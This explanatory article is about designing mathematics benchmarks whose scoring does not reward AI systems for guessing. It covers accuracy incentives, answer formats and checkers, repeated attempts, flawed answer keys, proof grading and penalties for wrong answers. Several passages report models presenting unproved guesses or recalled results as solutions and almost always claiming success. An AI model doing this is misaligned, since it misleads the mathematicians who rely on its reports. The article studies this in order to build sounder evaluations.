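# How to score AI answers to mathematical problems so that guessing is not rewarded

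## What a mathematics benchmark scores and why guessing pays

A mathematics benchmark is a set of problems and a marking rule that researchers use to measure how well an AI system does mathematics. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and generate written answers. The headline result is usually accuracy, the share of all questions that the system answered correctly. Accuracy counts both wrong answers and abstentions (responses such as "I don't know", or no answer at all) as failures, so a system loses nothing by guessing, and every correct guess raises its score.

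### Four formats

Most benchmarks use one of four formats: multiple choice, short final answer, written proof or formal proof. One small problem can illustrate the first three. If you put five points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, how many regions do the lines cut the disc into?

A benchmark can pose the problem as a multiple-choice question, with options such as 15, 16, 18 and 20, and use a program to check which one the system picked. It can also pose the problem as a short-answer question and use a program to compare the system's number with the stored answer, 16. Both methods are final-answer grading, which scores the result without checking how the system reached it.

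Final-answer grading is popular because it takes little work, even for very hard problems. FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses it for research-level problems. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, Yang-Hui He (2026) describes helping to write the hardest tier, where every answer had to be one exact number of some twenty digits or more, however abstract the question, so that nobody would have to check a proof. FrontierMath has hundreds of problems, while First Proof, a project that asks for proofs, works in batches of ten because human checking takes so much time.

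A written-proof question asks for the argument, and the grader reads the whole response. For the circle, it might ask for a proof that n points give one region, plus one for every pair of points, plus one for every set of four, provided no three lines meet at a point inside the circle. The grading instructions in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) use the seven-point scale of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Full marks require every key step, no false step and the right final answer, so a correct answer with a gap in the proof gets less than 7.

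In the formal-proof format the system writes its proof in a language such as Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. The circle problem takes some effort even to state in Lean, so here is a simpler claim, that n(n + 1) is even for every natural number n:

`theorem even_product (n : ℕ) : Even (n * (n + 1)) := Nat.even_mul_succ_self n`

The text before `:=` states the claim, and the text after it is the proof, which here is a single reference to a theorem already in Lean's library. Benchmark tasks are much harder. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluation platform MathArena, where one task is to prove in Lean that there are infinitely many different ways to arrange 840 equal balls in twelve dimensions so that they all touch a central one.

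### What people do with the scores

The visible use of benchmark scores is to rank models. By He's account, the best scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose from about zero in April 2025 to around 90% by the summer of 2026, and the leading companies' models were close together at the top. With scores that close, a few lucky answers can determine the models' order.

Developers also use scores before a model reaches a leaderboard. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that developers in effect optimise scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. If two candidate versions differ mainly in how readily they guess, the one that guesses more tends to score higher on accuracy.

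The third and most direct use of the mark on a mathematics problem is in reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. There, the mark can be the reward. The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) searches a response for a final answer and returns 1 if it matches the stored answer and 0 otherwise. A companion function adds 0.3 if the response contains any final answer, right or wrong. This is meant to encourage tidy formatting, but a system trained on the sum of the two scores would earn more for a wrong guess than for stopping without an answer.

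### Blind guesses, informed guesses and solutions

Three systems could all answer 16 to the circle problem and have very different claims to it.

One picks an option at random. This is a blind guess, and with four options it succeeds a quarter of the time.

Another system works through small cases. One point gives 1 region, two points give 2, three give 4 and four give 8. The count seems to double with each added point, so five points should give 16. This is an informed guess, because the system has evidence for the pattern but no argument that the doubling continues.

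The last one solves the problem. Suppose the lines are drawn one at a time. If a new line crosses k earlier ones, the crossings divide it into k + 1 pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. So the number of regions is 1, plus the number of lines, plus the number of crossings. Five points make 10 pairs, so there are 10 lines. Any four of the points form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross once, and there are 5 ways to choose four points, so there are 5 crossings. No crossings coincide, because three lines through one inside point would need six endpoints. The total is 1 + 10 + 5 = 16.

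Final-answer grading gives all of them a score of 1. They differ when there is a sixth point on the circle. If no three lines meet at the same place inside it, the 15 lines and 15 crossings make 31 regions, whereas doubling the previous count gives 32.

Systems do take such shortcuts, and their builders sometimes encourage them to. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes an entry to a contest of 50 olympiad-level problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 99,999. When fewer than 30 seconds remain, the program returns 0 for the current question. This is meant to get it through all 50 problems before the time limit, but it amounts to a blind guess, with no penalty for being wrong. One of the prompts tested in the paper tells the model to enumerate small cases, find a pattern and then either prove it "or compute the answer directly from the pattern". The contest would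 have accepted correct answers reached this way, but the prompt scored 37, a little under the 39.3 average for the standard prompt, so permission to extrapolate did not help.

Several groups have checked how often the reasoning behind correct answers is sound. For Epoch AI's *Beyond benchmark scores*, fourteen mathematicians examined 29 attempts by o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, to solve FrontierMath problems. Thirteen attempts reached the right answer, but in a substantial minority of those the model skipped part of the intended reasoning. In one case it formed a correct conjecture and used it to get the answer without trying to prove it. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) found that 66 of 996 correct answers (6.6%) came with reasoning that scored 3 or less on its scale for the quality of the steps.

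*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies 131 flaws in solutions that reached the correct answer. The solutions came from a small model whose training had rewarded only final answers. In 21 cases the model had generalised from a few examples, as in the doubling above. Another 21 were "miracle steps", in which the model stated the right result without deriving it. It probably recalled many of these results from memory. When the researchers made it answer without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the miracle-step problems, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. Recalling or extrapolating a correct answer does not amount to solving the problem, but rewarding only the final answer reinforces both.

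The same team then tried stronger models on 32 questions that seemed especially prone to this. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them through faulty reasoning, and o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them through faulty reasoning. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary questions, because the team chose only questions where every correct answer from the small model had been unsound. The models also date from 2025. Dekoninck and colleagues report that a more recent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, presented all its wrong final answers as guesses on MathArena's August 2026 questions. This is useful to a reader but doesn't affect the accuracy score, since a correct answer earns the full point even when it is labelled a guess.

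### Why answering is never worse than abstaining

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0. A system has a candidate answer that is correct with probability p. If it answers, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

If the system abstains, it scores 0. Since p cannot be negative, answering is never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever p is above zero. In game theory terms, answering dominates abstaining. The system therefore does not need to know p to choose to answer.

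Kalai and colleagues give a short proof that, however uncertain a system is, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose there are finitely many plausible answers, N in total, and at least one is correct. Whatever the system believes about which one that is, the answers' probabilities of being correct must add up to at least 1. At least one answer therefore has a probability of 1/N or more, so giving that answer has an expected score above 0, which is the score for abstaining.

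The exception is a question with no correct answer, where guessing earns nothing. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that a task asking for an example of some object is unsolvable if no such object exists. Abstaining earns nothing either, so the guesser is still no worse off.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) lists what guessing and declining to answer earn on several common benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, a random pick earns 0.25 on average and declining earns 0. On a question with 100,000 possible answers, a random pick earns 0.00001 on average, and on one with a twenty-digit answer it earns practically nothing. Long answers give much less protection against informed guesses. A system that has extrapolated a formula from small cases can use it to compute a twenty-digit answer as easily as a two-digit one, and the answer will be correct if the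 formula is.

Small gains add up over a whole test. With 100 questions, System A might solve 60 and say that it cannot do the other 40. System B might solve only 55, then guess on the other 45 and get one in five of those right.

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved | 60 | 55 |
| Correct guesses | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong guesses | 0 | 36 |
| Abstentions | 40 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 64% |
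| Coverage (share of questions answered) | 60% | 100% |
| Precision (share of answers that are correct) | 100% | 64% |

B ranks first on accuracy, even though it solves fewer problems than A and gives 36 wrong answers where A gives none. B overtakes A if more than 5 of its 45 guesses are correct, so any success rate above one in nine is enough.

The argument depends entirely on wrong answers and abstentions earning the same score, so it no longer applies once a benchmark penalizes wrong answers. It also shows only that guessing raises the expected score. Only experiments can show whether a particular model guesses more for that reason.

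### How common this scoring is

Kalai and colleagues checked how influential benchmarks treat abstentions. They examined the ten benchmarks used by four leaderboards, two of which collect existing tests and two of which have their own. An earlier version of the article, *Why language models hallucinate*, lists all ten. Nine use binary grading, which marks each response right or wrong and gives no credit for "I don't know". These nine include both of the purely mathematical benchmarks, Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems.

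The exception is WildBench, where a language model rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its rating guide, a reply that does not help the user gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors gets a 5 or 6, so even here an honest "I don't know" could score below a partly invented answer.

The review covers only ten benchmarks and uses leaderboards from June 2025, one of which has since stopped updating. But the team picked the benchmarks for their influence, and newer mathematics benchmarks such as FrontierMath also report the share of correct answers.

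The same article shows the effect in real models by comparing two of them on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that test factual knowledge, not mathematics. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. The older model has the higher accuracy, but GPT-5-mini is right about 43% of the time when it gives an answer, against 21% for o4-mini. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a less technical account, gives slightly different figures from an earlier run, with the two models in the same order.

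The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would count and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose enough to overtake o4-mini, 21.8% to 20.2%, while its error rate went from 20.8% to 76.7%. Roughly one in eleven of the extra answers it gave in this run was right.

These percentages do not apply to mathematics, where a system can often test a candidate answer before giving it, but the dominance argument holds for any subject.

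### What a wrong answer costs in mathematics

Benchmark operators can spot a wrong answer at once because they have an answer key, but a mathematician who asks an AI system an open question has none. If the system abstains, she knows within seconds that the problem is still unsolved. If it returns a false result with several pages of plausible argument, somebody has to read those pages and find the faulty step, and in the meantime other people may build on the result. Dekoninck and colleagues call checking proofs written by language models one of the main bottlenecks in using the models for research.

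A confident tone makes errors harder to catch. Yang-Hui He told Scientific American that people get scared when someone speaks with enough authority, and added, "I think o4-mini has mastered proof by intimidation". Another mathematician wrote in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that she would never trust a language model for a proof she could not verify herself.

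Even a correct guess leaves most of the work undone. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, observe that mathematicians accept a claim because someone has proved it, and normally reject a result that rests on faulty reasoning even if the number is right. The HorizonMath benchmark accepts a formula if it agrees with a very precise numerical value, but *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes HorizonMath's makers as calling these accepted answers "best regarded as conjectures until proven". A conjecture can be valuable to a mathematician if she knows it is one, but a score that counts only final answers gives a system no reason to say that its answer is a conjecture.

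## Writing questions and answer checks that a guess rarely passes

Before anyone sets a penalty for wrong answers, benchmark writers can make guesses fail more often by carefully choosing the form of the answer and the program that checks it. They can also require a system to succeed more than once.

### How often a blind guess succeeds

If N answers are equally likely, a blind guess is correct with probability 1/N. That is 20% for a question with five options and 0.1% for one whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the format used by the US school contest AIME. A long symbolic answer, such as a polynomial with a dozen coefficients, has so many possible values that a blind guess is almost never correct.

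| Answer format | One blind guess | Expected hits in 100 questions | Chance of at least one hit in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five options | 20% | 20 | almost 100% |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 0.1 | about 10% |
| Long symbolic answer | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

These figures assume that the correct answers are spread evenly over everything the format allows, which isn't always true. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, tested models on a set of probability problems with numerical answers. The answers in the test set took only 30 different values, so a system that had learned which values were common could guess correctly about 1 time in 30. A benchmark writer can catch this by listing the stored answers and finding the most common one. If it is the answer to 8% of the questions, a system that always gives it will score 8%.

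### Why informed guesses survive

Partial work reduces N by ruling out candidate answers. If a system can eliminate three of five options, its chance of guessing correctly rises to one in two. If it can show that an answer between 0 and 999 is a multiple of 100, only ten candidates remain. A symbolic answer can also be guessed once the system has found the right kind of formula.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents IMO-Bench, a set of olympiad-level tests developed at Google DeepMind. One problem asks for every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 began by trying a straight line, g(x) = ax + b. Substituting it gives a² = a + 20 and ab = 0, so a is 5 or −4 and b is 0, and only a = 5 makes the function increase. o3 then gave g(x) = 5x as the unique solution. This is correct,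 so final-answer grading would give it full marks, even though o3 never considered functions that aren't straight lines, and excluding those is the hard part of the problem.

Requiring a more detailed answer does catch careless guesses. Another IMO-Bench problem asks for all polynomials with leading coefficient 1 that satisfy a certain equation. A model tried degrees 2 and 4 and answered x² and x⁴ + ax² + b, with a and b free. But b has to be 6, so an answer check would reject it. If the model had done the algebra more carefully and found b = 6, the check would have accepted its answer, even though it was still an unproved guess.

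### Rewriting questions

Olympiads often ask whether some object exists, and a system that guesses yes or no can be right half the time, so Luong's team rewrote such questions. One asked whether there is a positive integer n such that a certain fraction in a, b and c equals n for infinitely many integer triples. The new version changes the fraction slightly and asks for the smallest such n. The answer is 3, which is harder to guess than "yes" but still among the first numbers a guesser would try.

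Counting questions work better. One problem asked which integers m ≥ 2 have a certain property, and the answer was all odd numbers and all powers of 2. The rewritten version asks how many such m there are from 2 to 2000. That range contains 999 odd numbers and 10 powers of 2, so the answer is 1009. A system that tests a few small cases and notices only the odd numbers will answer 999 and fail, but one that also notices the powers of 2 will answer 1009, even without a proof.

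The team also altered problems so that models could not rely on recalling them. They changed names and numbers, substituted variables and added irrelevant details. Five models tested on both versions scored between 1.8 and 3.5 percentage points lower on the altered problems. (The paper's text gives a gap of 11.2% for o4-mini, but its table shows 3.5 points.) Memory of the exact wording therefore explains only a small part of these models' scores, and some of the drop may come from the added difficulty instead.

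### FrontierMath's rule and its answer check

In *FrontierMath*, the announcement of Epoch AI's benchmark of the same name, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) describe the problems as "guessproof": the answers are large numbers or complex mathematical objects, "with less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly without the mathematical work". Reviewers check each problem for this property and confirm that shortcuts and pattern matching "generally cannot bypass" real understanding.

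The 1% limit means that guessing adds little to a score. The three lower tiers now have 285 private problems, so even if each only just met the limit, a system that guessed every answer would get about three right on average. The rule about shortcuts is harder to enforce because a reviewer has to foresee the shortcut, such as o3-mini-high's unproved conjecture.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the current procedure for testing a model on FrontierMath. The model can run Python code, and it submits its answer as a short Python function that takes no input and returns an object, often an integer or an expression in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. The function may run for up to 30 seconds, and a script compares the result with the stored answer. The prompt tells the model that a correct answer earns 1 point and that a wrong answer and no answer both earn 0, so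 the scoring doesn't discourage guessing, although a guess is unlikely to be correct. A model that has used 660,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) must submit an answer in its next message.

A script works well when the answer has one standard form, but other answers need a more flexible check. If the stored answer is "(−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞)", a simple text comparison would reject "all real numbers except −4", which is also correct. Luong and colleagues use a language model to decide whether two answers are equivalent. On 800 responses that humans had also graded, the model accepted 517 of the 525 correct ones, a true acceptance rate (s) of 98.5%, and 1 of the 275 wrong ones, a false acceptance rate (f) of about 0.4%.

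An imperfect check puts a floor under the success rate of guesses. If a guess is correct with probability p, it passes with probability

p × s + (1 − p) × f.

For a long symbolic answer, the chance p that a guess is right is almost zero, so the guess passes with a probability of about f, the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers. With f estimated at 0.4%, that is four times the 0.1% chance of blindly guessing a whole number from 0 to 999. The estimate rests on a single mistake, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. Still, making answers longer stops helping once the checker's errors outnumber the lucky guesses.

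*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) checks each answer in two ways. A program converts the answer into a SymPy expression and tests whether it equals the stored one, and a language model judges the answer separately. When the two disagree, a person looks at the response. This matters in a contest of 30 problems, where one checking error changes a single run's score by more than three points.

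Some questions can be scored without a stored answer. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, computers can verify certain results even when nobody has solved the problem yet. For example, if the task is to find a nontrivial factor of a very large number, a program can check the answer by division, and even a guess solves the problem if it divides the number evenly. This works only when the answer is a mathematical object and a program can test whether it has the required property.

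### Repeated attempts

Researchers often let a model try each problem many times. The most common score for this, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of k tries succeeds. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the problem passes with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model gets 64 tries and only one has to be correct, a guess that is right 5% of the time passes 1 − 0.95^64 = 96% of the time. If all 64 tries have to be correct, the probability of passing is 0.05^64, or about 5 × 10^−84.

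The strict rule also penalizes competent systems. A system that solves a problem 95% of the time has about a 4% chance (0.95^64) of getting all 64 tries right. Dragoi and colleagues propose a compromise called Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the tries are correct. If τ is 0.8, a problem counts when at least 52 of the 64 tries are correct.

| Rule | Guess that is right 5% of the time | System that is right 95% of the time |
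| --- | --- | --- |
| One try | 5% | 95% |
| Any of 64 tries correct | 96% | almost 100% |
| All 4 tries correct | 0.0006% | 81% |
| All 64 tries correct | almost 0 | 4% |
| At least 80% of 64 tries correct | almost 0 | over 99.99% |

The threshold separates the two systems almost perfectly, but it takes 64 runs per problem. Using four runs and requiring all of them to be correct blocks nearly all the same guesses, but it fails the good system about one time in five.

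The choice of rule can change conclusions about real models. On the probability problems with 30 possible values, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, reached a pass@k of 100% when Dragoi's team gave it 8,192 tries. On five kinds of problems that differed from the training problems of the models the team compared it with, it solved 14.9% at a threshold of 0.2 but only 1.1% at 0.8. The threshold also changed the ranking of two versions that the team trained further, using methods called GRPO and GSPO. GRPO led 22.7% to 20.3% at 0.2, and GSPO led 15.4% to 12.0% at 0.8.

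Multiple choice and pass@k are an especially bad combination. With five options and 64 tries, a blind guesser is practically certain to hit the right option at least once. *ProxyThinker* (2025) therefore drops all multiple-choice questions from MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images, before computing pass@k. It also gives the usual way to estimate the score from data. Researchers generate n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and compute

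1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With four answers, one of them correct, pass@2 comes out at 1 − 3/6 = 50%.

Even two runs can give quite different scores depending on how the benchmark combines them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in a run through its web app and six in a run on Epoch's own software. It solved eight problems in at least one run, so it solved four in both. Its score is therefore 17% if the benchmark counts a success in either run, 13% if it averages the runs, and 8% if it requires success in both.

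### Why repeats need variants

The formulas above assume that tries are independent, but many informed guesses are not. A system that relies on doubling in the circle problem will answer 16 every time, so 64 matching answers provide no more evidence than one. Asking the same question with six points exposes the reliance on doubling, because the pattern stops there.

*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google published in November 2026, combines repeats with variants. It has 544 text and image questions that people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The team kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once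 in four tries.

The researchers tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest. Across the 18 models, this strict score was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points lower than the most lenient score, which counts any success in four tries.

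These numbers don't measure guessing in mathematics. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, only a few of the families involve arithmetic, and the selection of seeds favoured questions that models tend to get wrong. But the design is easy to apply to mathematics. A writer who has a general solution to a problem can usually produce three more versions by changing the numbers, and should pick numbers for which the tempting pattern gives a wrong answer.

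### Wrong answer keys

A wrong stored answer makes the benchmark reject correct solutions and accept only responses that contain the same mistake. FrontierMath had many more of these errors than its makers thought. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put the known uncorrected errors at 2% of problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid.

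After human review, Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 147 of the original 350 problems (42%). It corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the three lower tiers, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in the hardest tier.

Errors on this scale can distort scores badly. In the hardest tier, 19 of the original 50 problems needed correction or removal. If all 19 had wrong stored answers, a system that solved every problem would have scored 62%. Tech Jack Solutions reported in May 2026 that Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician had scored 48% on this tier, which Epoch had not yet corrected. By He's account, the best scores that summer were around 90%. These figures come from different systems, so the rise reflects both better models and better answer keys. Separating the two effects requires marking the same responses against both versions.

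Answers that are hard to guess probably make these errors harder to notice. A mathematician may see at a glance that an answer of 3 is implausible, but would have no intuition about a particular twenty-digit number. Rewriting a question so that it has a single numerical answer also adds a step where the writer can make a mistake.

Long answers can help reveal errors in the answer key. If several different models give the same "wrong" twenty-digit answer, chance can't explain the agreement. Either the models share a mistake or the stored answer is wrong, and an expert should check which. A benchmark needs this review before it introduces penalties for wrong answers, because a wrong key would then take points away from a correct solver. Solvers would also need more confidence for answering to be worthwhile, since the key might be wrong.

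### How answer scores compare with proof scores

Even a perfect answer key would accept o3's answer of 5x, although o3 did not prove it. Researchers have compared models' scores for answers with their scores for proofs to find out how much this matters.

OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, was an early warning that a model can score well on FrontierMath and still do badly on proofs. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* noted that it scored 32% on FrontierMath with a Python tool but was nowhere near doing well at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Epoch's lead mathematician had expected a related model, o3, to "crush the IMO" because it had scored 25% on FrontierMath. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) then tested o3-mini and ten other models on the six proof problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each model tried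 every problem four times, and experts marked each proof out of 7. o3-mini averaged 0.9 points out of 42, or 2%. The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, got 30%.

The models in that test almost always claimed success, with the notable exception of two attempts in which o3 conceded that it could not produce a rigorous solution. The models also often found a pattern in small cases and asserted that it held in general, presenting an informed guess as a proof. The opposite mistake also occurred when a model called QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied a condition but gave only 2 as its final answer. Final-answer grading would have missed the good work in that response.

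MathArena's 2025 results show a similar gap for stronger models. Balunovic and colleagues ran models four times on each of 130 problems from four final-answer contests, where GPT-5 averaged 91.3% and Grok 4 averaged 90.4%. On the six problems of the 2025 IMO, where two experts graded each proof, GPT-5 scored 38% and Grok 4 scored 12%. These proof scores are generous because each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and picked the best in a knockout tournament that it judged itself. A grader who looked at some of the unselected proofs estimated that scores would have been below 10% without this selection. But IMO problems are also much harder than those in the final-answer contests, so the gap reflects difficulty as well as unsound reasoning.

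IMO-Bench has the same difficulty but covers more problems. Luong and colleagues gave models 400 short-answer problems and 60 proof problems. Half of the proof problems were basic and half were advanced, and 18 of the 30 advanced ones were new. Human experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7. The table shows some of the scores from August and September 2025.

| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
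| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| o4-mini | 67.9% | 37.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |

The change in the models' order is more informative than the size of the drop. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini are almost level on short answers, but Gemini is nearly 18 points ahead on basic proofs. Grok 4 beats GPT-5 by more than 7 points on short answers but trails it by 12 on basic proofs. Harder problems alone would lower every model's score but would not reorder the models like this. So answer scores were a poor guide to which of these models wrote better proofs. The top row deserves some caution because Google DeepMind used these benchmarks while developing that model.

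The cleanest test compares answers and proofs for the same problems. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, took 112 final-answer problems from MathArena and kept only solutions that reached the correct answer. Judges who had competed at the IMO or reached the last stage of their country's selection for it then decided whether each solution was also a valid proof. When a valid proof was required, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. These losses are much smaller than the gaps on IMO-Bench and MathArena, which suggests that harder problems accounted for much of those gaps.

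Mistakes by the judges may also explain part of the loss. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs in the wider collection and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs independently with probability q, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − q)² + q² = 0.904 and q is about 5%. If a share x of Gemini's correct answers had invalid proofs, the judges would reject 0.95x + 0.05(1 − x) of the proofs. They rejected 8%, so x is about 3%. The same calculation for o3 gives about 28%. These estimates assume that judges are as likely to reject a valid proof as to accept an invalid one, but the difference between the two models is too large for judging errors to explain.

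The losses of 8% and 30% describe models from 2025, which are now old. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best model got six or seven of the ten research-level problems right in First Proof's second batch, in June 2026. A benchmark designer who wants the figure for a current model needs someone to read a sample of its correct answers.

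## Setting the penalty for wrong answers and the credit for abstaining

Long answers and consistency rules make guesses fail more often, but they don't penalize failed guesses. To do that, a benchmark has to score wrong answers lower than abstentions. The size of the penalty depends on how confident a system should be before it answers.

### From penalty to threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If a system's candidate answer is correct with probability p, giving it has an expected score of

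p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays when p(1 + L) is greater than L, which means when

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L).

For a chosen threshold t, the penalty is L = t / (1 − t). Kalai and colleagues use penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 in their experiments. The table applies these penalties to System A (60 correct answers, 40 abstentions) and System B (64 correct, 36 wrong) from the earlier example.

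| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score of an answer that is 80% likely to be right | System A's total | System B's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 | 60 | 64 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 | 60 | 28 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 | 60 | −44 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 | 60 | −260 |

(A September 2025 preprint of the same article gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2. This is a misprint, since 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at 67%.)

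B leads only while the penalty is below one ninth of a point. For the two OpenAI models that Kalai's team compared on SimpleQA, any penalty above about 0.08 would have put GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini. With a penalty of 1, both models would have scored below zero, and a system that abstained on every question would have beaten them.

A reader can work out any of these scores from a system's coverage and precision:

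score per question = coverage × (1 + L) × (precision − t).

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) gives the same relation on a slightly different scale. A system gains from answering only if its precision is above the threshold. B's precision is 64%, which is enough at t = 50% but not at 75%. The formula also shows that if every system answers every question, a penalty spreads the scores out but does not change the ranking.

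People often call this a guessing penalty, but *The Lesson I Learned from Hating on the SAT's Guessing Policy* (Math with Bad Drawings, 2014) points out that the SAT, a US college entrance exam, could only take points off for wrong answers, because it could not detect whether a student had reasoned or guessed. Final-answer grading for AI has the same limitation. If a system doubles the number of regions in the circle problem and is 95% sure of the pattern, it should answer 16 even when the penalty is 9, and it will get the point. Penalties discourage answers that the system doubts, but not unproved answers that it believes.

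### Paying for abstentions instead

A benchmark can get the same effect without negative marks by paying t points for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. To see why, take the scores 1, 0 and −L, multiply each by 1 − t and then add t. A correct answer still earns 1, an abstention now earns t, and a wrong answer earns

−L(1 − t) + t = −t + t = 0.

Every score has gone through the same multiplication and addition, so whichever choice had the higher expected score before still has it. More generally, if a correct answer earns C, an abstention A and a wrong answer W, the threshold is

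t = (A − W) / (C − W).

Researchers use several versions of this rule. Terven and colleagues choose the scores so that the expected gain from answering is simply p − t. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps every reward between −1 and 1. With a threshold of 75%, the versions look like this:

| Version | Correct | Abstain | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
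| Penalty | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Abstention credit | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Terven and colleagues | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Rewards between −1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

These scoring rules all give a system the same incentive, but some are easy to misread. With the abstention credit, System B scores 0.64 per question, which is less than the 0.75 a system would score by answering nothing, but can look respectable on its own. With the penalty, B scores −0.44, which is clearly poor. Kalai's team prefers the abstention credit because the incentive is easier to explain to a model. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports results on both scales where the choice affects how they look. A benchmark that uses the credit should at least print the always-abstain score next to every result.

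### The classical correction for multiple choice

Exam boards traditionally set the penalty according to the number of options. With N options, a wrong answer loses 1/(N − 1) points, and the threshold is

t = [1/(N − 1)] / [1 + 1/(N − 1)] = 1/N.

This is the success rate of a blind guess, so a blind guess has an expected score of 0. AP exams, which US high school students take for college credit, used to work this way. According to College Explorations (2010), they deducted a third of a point for a wrong answer on questions with four options and a quarter on questions with five.

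The correction makes only blind guessing pointless. If a student can rule out one of five options, guessing among the rest has an expected score of 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/4, or about 0.06. Ruling out two raises it to 0.17, and ruling out three raises it to 0.38. One school mathematics contest gives 4 points for a correct answer and takes away 1 for a wrong one. Its rules, *Rules for the Individual Exam and Ciphering Rounds*, advise students to guess at random as soon as they can definitely exclude a choice.

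The correction is nearly useless on short-answer questions. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, N is 1,000, the penalty is 1/999 and the threshold is 0.1%. A system that has extrapolated a pattern from four small cases will be far more confident than that, so a designer who wants to discourage informed guesses has to choose the threshold directly rather than derive it from the answer format.

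*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied the classical correction to 31 language models, using 1,000 questions from each of three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. The resulting ranking was close to the ranking by plain accuracy. The coverage formula predicts this for models that seldom abstain, and the strong GPT-5 models in the study rarely abstained.

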